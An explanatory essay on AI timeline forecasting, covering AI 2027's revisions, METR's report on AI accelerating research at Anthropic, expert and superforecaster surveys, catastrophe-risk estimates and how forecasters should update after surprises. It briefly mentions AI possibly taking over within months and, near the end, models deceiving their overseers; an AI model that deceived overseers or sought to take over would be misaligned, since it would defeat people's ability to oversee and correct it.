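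Intermediate results help only if forecasters agree on what they mean. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast higher test scores than those who expected it later. But two people can forecast the same scores and still disagree about the date if one of them thinks tests are a poor guide to real ability. Epoch AI calls this a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, and the company Mechanize.

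### The AI 2027 forecasts and their revisions in 2025

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described how AI might automate coding early in 2027 and become far better than the best humans at almost everything by the end of that year. They chose 2027 because it was their most likely year, but their medians were later. For example, if the chances of arrival were 10% before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, the most likely year would be 2027 but the median would fall in 2029. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists several newspapers that exaggerated the change in the forecasts by comparing the old most likely year with a new median.

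The first step in the scenario was a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at the leading company can do, much faster and more cheaply. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) gave median arrival dates of 2030 and 2028, respectively. Three forecasters from the company FutureSearch gave a combined median of 2033. The 80% ranges began in 2026 or 2027 and ended in 2040 for Jurkovic and after 2050 for the others.

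One of their two models extended METR's measurements of the longest software tasks that AI can complete. In March 2025 the best public model completed 15-minute tasks 80% of the time, and Lifland's median guess was that a superhuman coder would need to manage 10-year tasks. At 2,000 working hours a year, a 10-year task is 80,000 times longer than a 15-minute one, a gap of about 16 doublings. At 4.5 months per doubling, AI would reach 10-year tasks in about 73 months, in spring 2031. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, it would take 37 months, until spring 2028. Lifland considered steady and accelerating growth equally likely. This calculation leaves out other parts of the model, such as AI speeding up research.

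The group's later model has the same weakness. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing one setting, which controls whether task lengths grow faster than exponentially, can move the date of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049.

In May 2025, after criticism of the method, Lifland moved the medians of his two models from 2027 and 2028 to 2029 and 2030. He and his coauthors later found an error in the code that estimated how much AI would speed up research on the way to a superhuman coder. In one example, the speed-up at the halfway point should have been 1.87 times, but the code gave 3.06. The error had made the median about nine months too early.

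In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the model. With Lifland's settings, the new model forecast that a superhuman coder would arrive in December 2031, 3.25 to 5 years later than the old time-horizon model had forecast. The table breaks down the five-year difference.

| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can automate coding | about 2 years |
| Computing power and staff grow more slowly | about 1 year |
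| Experiments need computing power as well as staff | about 1 year |
| New estimates, mostly of how task lengths grow | about 1 year |

AI's measured progress on long tasks fell short of the earlier forecast, but this accounted for only 0.6 years of the delay. Most of the rest came from correcting the forecasting model, which had wrongly assumed that software improvements do not get harder to find. Kokotajlo's intuition was that full coding automation was less than five years away, but he mostly deferred to the model.

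FutureSearch had expected a later date from the start, because of research bottlenecks, the companies' commercial priorities and government intervention. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* adds that a forecaster working inside a model can easily overlook factors the model leaves out. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo, Lifland and Jurkovic all drifted towards its own position during 2025, and that Kokotajlo and Lifland then "snapped back" in early 2026.

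### Earlier dates again in 2026

In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the arrival of an automated coder, AI that could replace a company's whole coding staff, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the change mainly to faster growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete, as measured by METR. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the task length an automated coder would need to reach from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

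A calculation separates the effects of the two changes. Starting from the 1.5-hour record of April 2026, three-year tasks were 12 doublings away, which would take 66 months at the old pace and 48 at the new one. One-year tasks were about 10.4 doublings away, which would take 42 months at the new pace. Roughly three quarters of the 24-month reduction therefore came from measured progress and a quarter from Kokotajlo's impression of one model.

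Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario, AI 2027, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated in February that AI was advancing at about 65% of the pace the scenario described. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75% or 84%. The blog Second Thoughts objected that the overall figure mostly reflected things like test scores and data centres, while uplift, the speed-up that AI gives to research on AI software, was at only 17% of the predicted level. Someone on the AI 2027 side replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario's figures.

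In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%, depending on the measures and the averaging method. It also began forecasting from revenue and coding uplift, the speed-up that AI gives programmers, as well as task lengths. Kokotajlo's median guesses were that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the excess of this speed-up over 1 doubled every five months, and that full automation would mean a 20-fold speed-up. The excess would then grow from 1 to 19 in about 21 months, putting full automation in spring 2028. Starting instead from a 4-fold speed-up, the average in an Anthropic staff survey, would put it in autumn 2027, and starting from a 1.2-fold speed-up, the top of the range in a METR study, would put it in spring 2029.

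Kokotajlo's forecasts based on uplift, revenue and task lengths nearly agreed, which made him slightly more confident. But he had supplied the guesses behind all of them, so they could share an error, as polls do. Less than three months later he changed his forecast dates again.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on November 10 that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher during 2027. They define this roughly as AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

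The main reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, that means AI sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (2 to the power 0.8). Kokotajlo's August model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress that much by November.

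The estimate is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration of 1.3 to 3 times, which would put AI's contribution between about 1.2 and 2.4 times. Anthropic, which had the right to redact confidential information, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR noted that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Lifland and colleagues used the new evidence to estimate a date in several ways. Keeping only the runs of their existing model that matched METR's estimate gave February 2027. Extending the trend in AI's research judgement gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its work AI does gave late 2027, and extending staff estimates of their own speed-up gave mid-2028. Most of these calculations depend on data from a single company, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks.

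The table shows the two authors' median forecasts since 2022 of when AI will match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The April 2026 entries apply the authors' announced shift of about 1.5 years.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 (first half; July) | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |
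| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |
| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 (range across all authors) | same |

### Learning or reacting to the news

Kokotajlo's April 2026 revision looks the most like learning. In December 2025 he had listed what would change his mind, including faster growth on benchmarks and AI revenue at least quadrupling in 2026. Benchmark growth then sped up, revenue grew quickly, and he moved his date in the direction he had said he would.

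The December 2025 revision is harder to judge. The forecasters fixed a coding error and a mistake about how hard software progress is. They also chose a more pessimistic assumption about how much AI would speed up research before it could automate coding. Eleven months later, METR's report suggested that AI was speeding up research far more than the revised model allowed. If METR is right, the forecasters corrected an overestimate and then missed in the opposite direction, as British pollsters did in 2017.

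Some revisions had less to do with evidence than others. Lifland moved his forecast from 2060 to 2050 in July 2022 because he had badly underestimated the MATH and MMLU test scores, which is a clear case of learning from a scored forecast. He recalls only that his change from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024 was partly due to spending time around people with shorter timelines, which resembles herding among pollsters. Forecasters' own estimates can also be unsteady. In a comment on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, one forecaster gave detailed dates, then withdrew part of the answer after examining it more closely and said the views "aren't that stable on reflection".

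General opinion about AI has shifted more than measured progress has. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls that in October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought they would need another decade. Two months later he compared the change in programming to a magnitude-9 earthquake. Over the same period the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 40 benchmarks, kept rising at the faster pace it had followed since September 2024. The new Claude Opus 4.5 had made agents reliable enough to use, so people had some reason to change their minds. But anyone following the index had less reason to lengthen their timelines in the autumn or shorten them so abruptly in the winter.

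The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also changed his mind in November 2026. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expected AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of AI's advance in mathematics was a major reason. Forecasters had badly underestimated that advance, which was good evidence that their models underestimated the speed of progress. It is weaker evidence about other fields because, as Wiblin notes, AI improves fastest where it gets plentiful feedback, and computers can check a proof.

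Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, expects a longer wait. In a debate on Patel's podcast that month, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that people are updating too quickly on METR's report. Tadepalli at first largely endorsed its findings and still accepts them as evidence about automating AI research. But the report does not address the main point in dispute, which is whether an AI that excels at AI research would soon excel at everything else. People with long timelines often expect a delay between the two because other fields lack good training data. Tadepalli also thinks more computing power for experiments probably explains part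 of the acceleration.

Others went further than the AI Futures Project. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Her 2020 report had given a median of 2050 for AI with an impact at least as great as the Industrial Revolution. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.

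Some of these forecasts can soon be scored. Anthropic has predicted extremely capable AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* forecasts that events will clearly falsify this by the middle of that year. The article also forecasts that AI might speed up research engineering by about 2 times by early 2027, which may already be too low if METR is right. The AI Futures Project forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. If that condition holds, the forecast can be scored at the end of that year.

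### Panels and surveys give later dates

Large groups of experts expect advanced AI much later than the *AI 2027* authors do, and their answers depend heavily on the question.

| Group | Date asked | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2023 | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | All occupations become fully automatable | 2116 |
| Metaculus and Manifold users | late 2025 | AGI | 2030 |
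| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2047 |

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI that can do almost everything people can. In the 2023 survey, researchers' forecasts for when machines would outperform people at every task and when they could do every job differ by 69 years, although a machine that can do the first should be able to do the second. The researchers also gave very different answers depending on whether they were asked for the probability of an event by a certain year or the year by which it would reach a certain probability. The AI Futures Project takes this as a sign that most of them had not thought much about the question. Even so, the 2047 forecast for machines outperforming people at every task was 13 years earlier than in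 a similar survey a year before.

LEAP defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost. The dates of 2050 and 2047 apply only if most of the panel agrees before 2100 that such a system exists, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. Including the other 20% moves the experts' median to about 2057, which is approximate because it combines medians from different questions.

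The panel's definition is stricter than the AI Futures Project's only in its requirements on cost and commercial release, so definitions do not explain a gap of more than twenty years. Timing explains some of it, because the panel answered before the autumn's mathematical breakthroughs and METR's November report. The panel was probably also too cautious given the evidence it already had. Its median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030. The record reached 3.1 hours during the survey, and even if it doubled only every seven months, the pace before mid-2024, it would pass eight hours in early 2027.

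Only one question in the spring 2026 survey had also been asked in 2025. It asked how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies. The average forecast rose, more among superforecasters than among experts. In 2025 the largest group of superforecasters, 38%, thought AI would most likely be a "technology of the decade", like credit cards. In 2026 the largest group, 43%, chose "technology of the century", like electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 74% of the people who answered both times stayed within one point of their earlier forecast on the ten-point scale. Another 15% raised theirs by more than a point and 11% lowered theirs by more than a point, so the average changed far less than some individual forecasts.

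In 2025, the Institute's first LEAP report wrongly described a survey result as a 23% chance of a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI compresses years of research into days or weeks and surpasses any human software engineer. The survey had asked experts what share of the panel would later say that the rapid scenario best matched reality. The figure is therefore a forecast of other people's opinions, and can't be converted into a probability of rapid progress. Someone certain that progress would be moderate, but expecting 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario, would also have answered 23%. The Institute corrected the wording after readers pointed out the problem.

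### Forecasts of catastrophe

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, and the median superforecaster put it at about 2%. A catastrophe meant an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Superforecasters' strong record on short-range questions might seem like a reason to trust them on this long-range one too.

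The Forecasting Research Institute compared each participant's accuracy on the tournament's 38 resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were close to zero for every risk, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants and the least accurate quarter did not differ consistently in how worried they were.

That result doesn't prove that forecasting skill is irrelevant to judging risk. With only 38 questions, luck accounts for much of the difference between participants' scores, and this hides real correlations. If lasting skill accounted for a tenth of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.09, too small to distinguish from zero among 169 people. Few of the questions concerned AI, and the experts may have done better on those only because they expected faster change of every kind.

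By 2026, superforecasters were no longer consistently more cautious than experts. In LEAP, they gave earlier dates than experts for AGI and for eight-hour software tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. The superforecasters may have learned from underestimating AI, but LEAP and the tournament used different panels and questions.

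The same survey, from May and June 2026, asked about an AI catastrophe under two scenarios. The table gives the median expert's probability.

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress increases the risk more than twelvefold by 2030, and about fivefold by 2050 and 2100. Experts attributed about two thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI in the rapid scenario, and about 30% in the slow one. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

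A forecaster's timeline therefore largely determines their estimate of risk. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, each 10-point increase in the chance of rapid progress would add 0.8 points to the risk by 2100. LEAP's 23% was never a probability, so the 3.8% risk that comes from using it as the chance of rapid progress is not a valid estimate. Experts asked after the events of autumn 2026 could give rapid progress a much higher chance than 23%.

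Some of LEAP's other risk forecasts will resolve sooner. Experts thought that if AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, there is a 25% chance that it will happen by 2031. Combined with their 62% forecast for such an event by 2050, that gives about a 16% chance by 2031. They also forecast that cybercrime losses reported to the FBI would rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow, or $31 billion if it is rapid. Counting those losses may be easier than determining how much of them AI caused.

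Experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The order did not count as such a restriction because Anthropic had already released the models.

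## How AI forecasters should update after a surprise

Adjusting polls by the full size of the last miss never made them more accurate than leaving them alone, and several fixes that pollsters adopted led to misses in the opposite direction. The polling record favours small corrections aimed at a known cause. The AI record is less clear, because forecasters who adjusted only partly for faster progress in test scores often still forecast too low.

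### Finding the cause of the miss

AI Digest's respondents forecast only about half of the revenue that AI companies reached at the end of 2025. Epoch AI checked several possible causes, including whether people had confused annualised revenue (the current rate projected over a year) with the total for 2025. Of the 33 people who explained their answers, nine clearly used annualised revenue, two clearly used the full-year total and 22 were vague, so this confusion was probably not the main cause.

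Part of the miss came from the survey's outdated starting figure. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $21.8 billion from the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion. The outdated figure therefore explains about $5.8 billion of the $14.4 billion miss, and faster growth explains the rest. A forecaster who responded by doubling the next revenue forecast would be correcting for an outdated figure that was no longer there. Some British pollsters probably made the same mistake in 2017, when they corrected twice for having too few non-voters in their samples.

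Forecasters sometimes have to revise a forecast before they understand the error. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast dates into 2027 without reaching a strong conclusion about why their model had been wrong. If the new dates are right, waiting for a full inquiry would have used up much of the remaining time. But the new dates relied heavily on METR's estimate of AI's contribution at Anthropic, so any error in that estimate carried over into the dates.

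Tadepalli thinks METR attributed too much of the speed-up in progress to AI and too little to computing power for experiments. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, having twice the trend level of experimental computing power makes progress 1.24 times as fast. METR put the total speed-up at about 2 times, so Greenblatt's figure would lower AI's contribution only from about 1.7 times to 1.6. Tadepalli expects the two causes to matter about equally, which would require roughly three times the trend level of experimental computing power if each doubling has the same effect.

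Tadepalli also doubts Anthropic staff's reports that AI made them up to 12 times faster. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the newest models, and Tadepalli calculates that their answers imply a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. But OpenAI's question compared the newest models with GPT-5.2, an earlier model, rather than with no AI, so this estimate leaves out any speed-up from GPT-5.2 itself.

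### How much of the miss to correct

The best fraction of an error to carry into the next forecast equals the correlation between successive errors. For forecasts of AI test scores, that correlation seems to be positive, but its size is uncertain. Steinhardt's compromise forecast for 2023 was that the record score on MATH would rise at 60% of its recent pace, and it rose at 55%.

A similar compromise failed in 2025. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) recalls being unsure in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the faster and slower trends, but progress stayed on the faster one. In August 2025, Todd forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026, but AI had reached 94% by September 2026.

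Forecasters should apply the correction to the rate of growth, not to the score. Hypermind's forecast for MATH in 2022 was 37.6 points too low, and adding 37.6 points to its next forecast of 64.1% would have given an impossible 101.7%. Todd made a related mistake by treating a rise from 10% to 12% as equal to one from 2% to 4%. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is equivalent to one from 10% to 20%.

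### Widening the range

After a surprise, forecasters should usually widen their range as well as move its centre, because the surprise is evidence that their model was missing something. Only 58% of the 80% ranges for AI revenue in 2025 contained the result. If errors follow a bell curve, the ranges would have had to be about 60% wider for 80% of them to contain it. This estimate is rough because it comes from one question with one outcome. The same forecasters' ranges for test scores needed no widening, which is a reason to widen only the kind of forecast that failed.

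After a surprise, forecasters should widen their range on both sides. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) describes how each of them adjusted the results of their shared model. Halstead thought the model was too confident and cut its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%. Lifland moved the date later to allow for unknown mistakes. Both adjustments allowed for mistakes only in the direction of later dates. Moving the date later had worked with their previous model, which gave December 2028 for a similar milestone when Lifland's own median was 2030. But less than three months after the update, METR's report suggested that progress was much faster than the model allowed.

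AI forecasters should not widen their ranges after every piece of news. An author at the AI Futures Project told a reader that new data should reduce uncertainty on average, but that uncertainty "could easily go up", especially if the expected date moves later and the probability spreads over more years.

### Testing a fix and keeping a record

Before adopting a fix, a forecaster can try it on old questions, including questions that did not prompt it. The table applies Steinhardt's 60% rule to both tests he forecast for June 2023.

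| Test | Full recent pace | 60% of recent pace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 85.1% | 71.2% | 69.6% |
| MMLU | 81.9% | 76.1% | about 86% |

The rule removes nearly all the error on MATH but more than doubles it on MMLU. The average error across the two benchmarks still falls from about 10 points to 6, but two scores from the same year are a small sample. Passing such a test is also weak evidence that a rule will work, as ComRes and Opinium found in 2017.

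Running the old method alongside the new one gives a fairer comparison, because both were built before the next result was known. The AI Futures Project did this in August 2026, when it kept its task-length method alongside the two new ones and each author chose how much weight to give each method.

Parallel methods are less informative if the forecaster adjusts them until they agree. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the authors' existing views may have subconsciously biased their choice of inputs. They tried to choose the inputs before looking at the results, but Lifland had already seen the output of a simplified version. They had also removed some old predictions from their comparison of real progress with the *AI 2027* scenario, which may explain part of the rise in the estimated pace from 65% to between 70% and 90%.

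Forecasters should write down what they expect, and how they will score it, before the result arrives. The August post calls public attention to AI the scenario's biggest predictive error, but adds that the survey question may have been the wrong measure, since AI seems much more prominent than the responses suggest. That may be right, but the explanation would be stronger if the scenario had named a second measure in advance.

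Redwood Research wanted Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 to be more precise and include intermediate predictions. The debate on Patel's podcast ended with two forecasts that should be easier to check. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Neither outcome is perfectly defined, but by the end of 2027 it should be clear which forecast was closer.

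Forecasters should record the direction of each miss and score different kinds of question separately. The Metaculus forecasts in Prieto's review leaned neither way overall, because underestimates of test scores offset overestimates of other measures. A forecaster who looked only at the total would have missed both errors.

### Revisions that a forecaster can see coming

Joe Carlsmith, who had written a report on AI risk, argued in 2023 that many people will become more worried each time they see a better AI system, even if they already expect such systems. If so, they should be more worried now, because under probability theory a forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is.

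The rule allows a forecaster to predict the likely direction of a change. Suppose a forecaster is 99% sure who won an election and is about to read the result. The probability will almost certainly rise to 100%, but it has a 1% chance of falling to zero. Weighted by their chances, the small rise and the large fall cancel out. A forecaster should revise now only if the expected changes do not cancel.

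Carlsmith applies this to GPT-6, which was still a future model when he wrote. Suppose someone thinks GPT-6 has an 80% chance of being frighteningly capable, and would put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their risk estimate today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. If they say 18% instead, they are ignoring a revision they already expect.

He had made this mistake himself. His report put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance of the relevant advanced systems at 65%, which implied a risk of about 8% if the systems arrived. He realised that he would be much more worried than that if he faced such a system. If he had expected to put the risk at 20% in that case, for example, his overall estimate should have been at least 13%.

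The rule also limits how far a probability is likely to move. The chance that it will ever double should be at most 50%, and the chance that it will ever rise tenfold at most 10%. Someone who puts a risk at 1% should therefore be at least 90% sure of never putting it at 10%. Likewise, someone who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe should see at most a 1% chance of their confidence ever falling to 99%.

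Commenters on Carlsmith's essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* pointed out that a forecaster who updates correctly can still revise in the same direction for years. If catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year until 2050 and none afterwards, the remaining risk falls every year that nothing happens. In Carlsmith's own example, the estimate rises. A boat has an 80% chance of meeting a waterfall, and one waterfall in ten is deadly, so the risk of death is 8%. When no sign appears marking the river as clear, the passengers learn that there is a waterfall, and the risk rises to 10%, although they will probably survive.

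Timeline forecasts need care because the rule applies to probabilities, not median dates. In the earlier example of a constant yearly chance and a five-year median wait, the median date slips every year that advanced AI does not arrive, which looks like a predictable revision. But the chance of arrival within the original five years falls from 50% to 43% if AI does not arrive in the first year, which is 87% likely, and rises to 100% if it does. Weighted by likelihood, the average is still 50%. Forecasters can check their revisions against the rule only if they publish the probability for a fixed year as well as a median.

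Another commenter raised slow learning, citing work by the economists Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson on financial markets' expectations of interest rates. A forecaster might think AI scores will probably rise by 5 points a year but could rise by 15. If 15 is correct and the results are noisy, the forecaster may raise the forecast several years in a row, even though each revision was unpredictable at the time. Slow learning can therefore excuse a run of past underestimates, but not a forecaster who has noticed the run, expects it to continue and still doesn't raise the forecast.

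Repeated reversals are harder to defend. One commenter calculated the chance that a probability goes from 20% to 30% and back ten times. Each rise has a chance of at most 2/3 and each fall at most 7/8, so ten round trips have a chance of at most (2/3 × 7/8)¹⁰, or about 0.5%. Two round trips have a chance of up to about a third, so a couple of reversals in timeline forecasts are not a sign of bad reasoning.

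This assumes that the later judgement will be better. Someone afraid of flying can predict that a crash will feel more likely once they are on the plane, but should not raise their estimate now because of that. On AI, Carlsmith trusts his future self more than his present one because his future self will have more evidence. But he says that someone who would accept alarming evidence must also accept reassuring evidence.

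### Does the polling record apply to AI?

An AI ability that arrives earlier than forecast is still there the next year, so every later forecast has to start from the new level. That is a large revision even if the forecaster expects future progress to be no faster than before. Polling errors are different, because the miss in 2016 did not change what voters thought in 2018.

Forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated AI's technical progress. According to Todd, a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a long-unsolved mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. AI solved such a problem in 2026. Todd had given a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027. He thinks superforecasters underestimated progress most, while the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. If errors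 repeat this reliably, the correlation between successive errors may be well above 0.5, in which case correcting fully for the last error would be more accurate than not correcting at all.

But few of these misses are independent, because the same advances in language models caused many of them. Mowshowitz also describes many people revising their timelines after the same METR report. Ten forecasters who change their minds because of one document provide little more evidence than one forecaster would.

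Some AI forecasts have also been too high. AI Digest's respondents overestimated public concern about AI. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths projected from test scores with those measured on real work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the projections were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figures and 41 times longer than Google's. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* had estimated a gap of only 2 to 3 times between METR's tasks and random internal ones.

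Part of that disagreement may come from impossible tasks, an objection that Naam discusses. Suppose 15% of a company's internal tasks would fail for reasons unrelated to their length, such as missing information. An AI would then have to complete 94% of the remaining tasks to reach 80% overall, which sharply lowers the measured task length. If 20% were impossible, no AI could do better than 80%. The projections may still be far too high, but the size of the gap is a poor guide to how much to correct them.

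Timeline forecasts have also reversed direction. The AI Futures Project moved its dates later in December 2025 and earlier in April 2026. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered its estimate of the chance of very short timelines after OpenAI released GPT-5. In 2026, Redwood's researcher shifted towards expecting faster progress.

For test scores and technical milestones, forecasters should probably correct most of the error in their predicted rate of progress. They have less reason to do so for AI's effects on society. Todd notes that most forecasters rightly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Revenue is an exception, which forecasters underestimated again in 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of the year, but it reached $100 billion by July.

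### A worked example: a milestone two years early

Suppose a forecaster's median dates for three AI milestones are 36, 60 and 96 months away, but the first arrives after 12 months. The table shows how many more months the forecaster should then expect the other two to take, under different explanations for the early arrival.

| Cause of the early arrival | Second milestone | Third milestone |
|---|---|---|
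| No surprise (original forecast) | 48 months | 84 months |
| General pace is three times faster, and stays so | 8 | 20 |
| General pace was faster, and half of the speed-up lasts | 14 | 35 |
| One-off jump, then the original pace | 24 | 60 |
| Only that test was easier than expected | 48 | 84 |
| The question was loosely worded | 48 | 84 |

If the general pace caused the miss, the forecaster divides the remaining gaps by the ratio of the new pace to the old. The second milestone was forecast for 24 months after the first, so at three times the pace it is 8 months away. "Half of the speed-up" in the table means half on a logarithmic scale, or about 1.7 times the original pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo did a similar calculation after finding that progress was at about 65% of the speed in *AI 2027*. In that scenario, AI goes from full coding automation to superintelligence in 2027. They moved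 this leap to between late 2027 and mid-2029, and then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff.

If that test alone was easier than expected, the other dates should stay the same, but the forecaster should still check which milestones resemble the test. A Redwood Research researcher had expected AI to handle coding tasks about 4 times longer than METR's when the answers were easy to check, but the actual figure was about 20 times. That error should shift forecasts for other easily checked work much more than forecasts for work that needs human judgement.

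If the question resolved early because it was loosely worded, the ability the forecaster had in mind is still 24 months away. Later questions with the same wording may also resolve early, so the forecaster should expect earlier resolution dates for them but keep the same dates for the abilities.

Now suppose the forecaster gives 50% to a lasting faster pace, 30% to the test and 20% to the wording. The median time to the second milestone is about 8 months if the pace is faster and about 48 months under the other two explanations. If the 80% range under each explanation runs from half the median to double it, the combined median is about 20 months and the combined 80% range is 5 to 76 months, compared with 24 to 96 before the surprise. The chance that the milestone arrives within a year rises from under 1% to 39%.

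The 20-month median is a poor summary because it depends heavily on the weights. With a 40% weight on the faster pace, the median would be 29 months, and with 60% it would be 13. The forecaster should publish both dates and the weights, and look for evidence that helps distinguish between the explanations.

Another test could provide it. Suppose an unrelated test would be ahead of schedule 80% of the time if the general pace were faster, and 20% otherwise. If it is ahead, the weight on the faster pace rises from 50% to 80% and the median falls to about 10 months. If it isn't, the weight falls to 20% and the median rises to about 40 months. The two results are equally likely, so the expected weight is still 50% and the forecaster has no reason to update before seeing the result. A forecaster who feels sure the second test will be ahead should already give the faster pace more than 50%.

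### Updating estimates of risk

Faster progress leaves less time for safety work. In the worked example, the surprise lowers the chance that a two-year safety project finishes before the second milestone from 90% to about 46%. That change alone may justify starting the project sooner or splitting it into shorter pieces.

An early milestone does not show how dangerous an AI system with a given ability would be. A forecaster who accepts LEAP's risk figures and now thinks rapid progress is more likely should raise their estimate of the overall risk of catastrophe. LEAP's median expert put that risk at 10% if progress is rapid. Raising this figure too, because rapid progress leaves less time to prepare, would probably count the same effect twice, since the experts already had rapid progress in mind.

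One piece of evidence can justify updates of different sizes on different questions. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) updates strongly towards AI research becoming fully automated sooner, but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating after that point. The METR report is direct evidence of how much AI is already speeding up research, but only indirect evidence of whether the feedback will be strong enough to keep progress accelerating.

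Forecasters should change their estimate of the risk at a given level of AI ability when they learn something about the systems themselves, such as whether models deceive their overseers or whether safety methods still work on stronger ones. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament showed that a good short-range record is not enough to settle whose risk estimate to trust. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, more of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.
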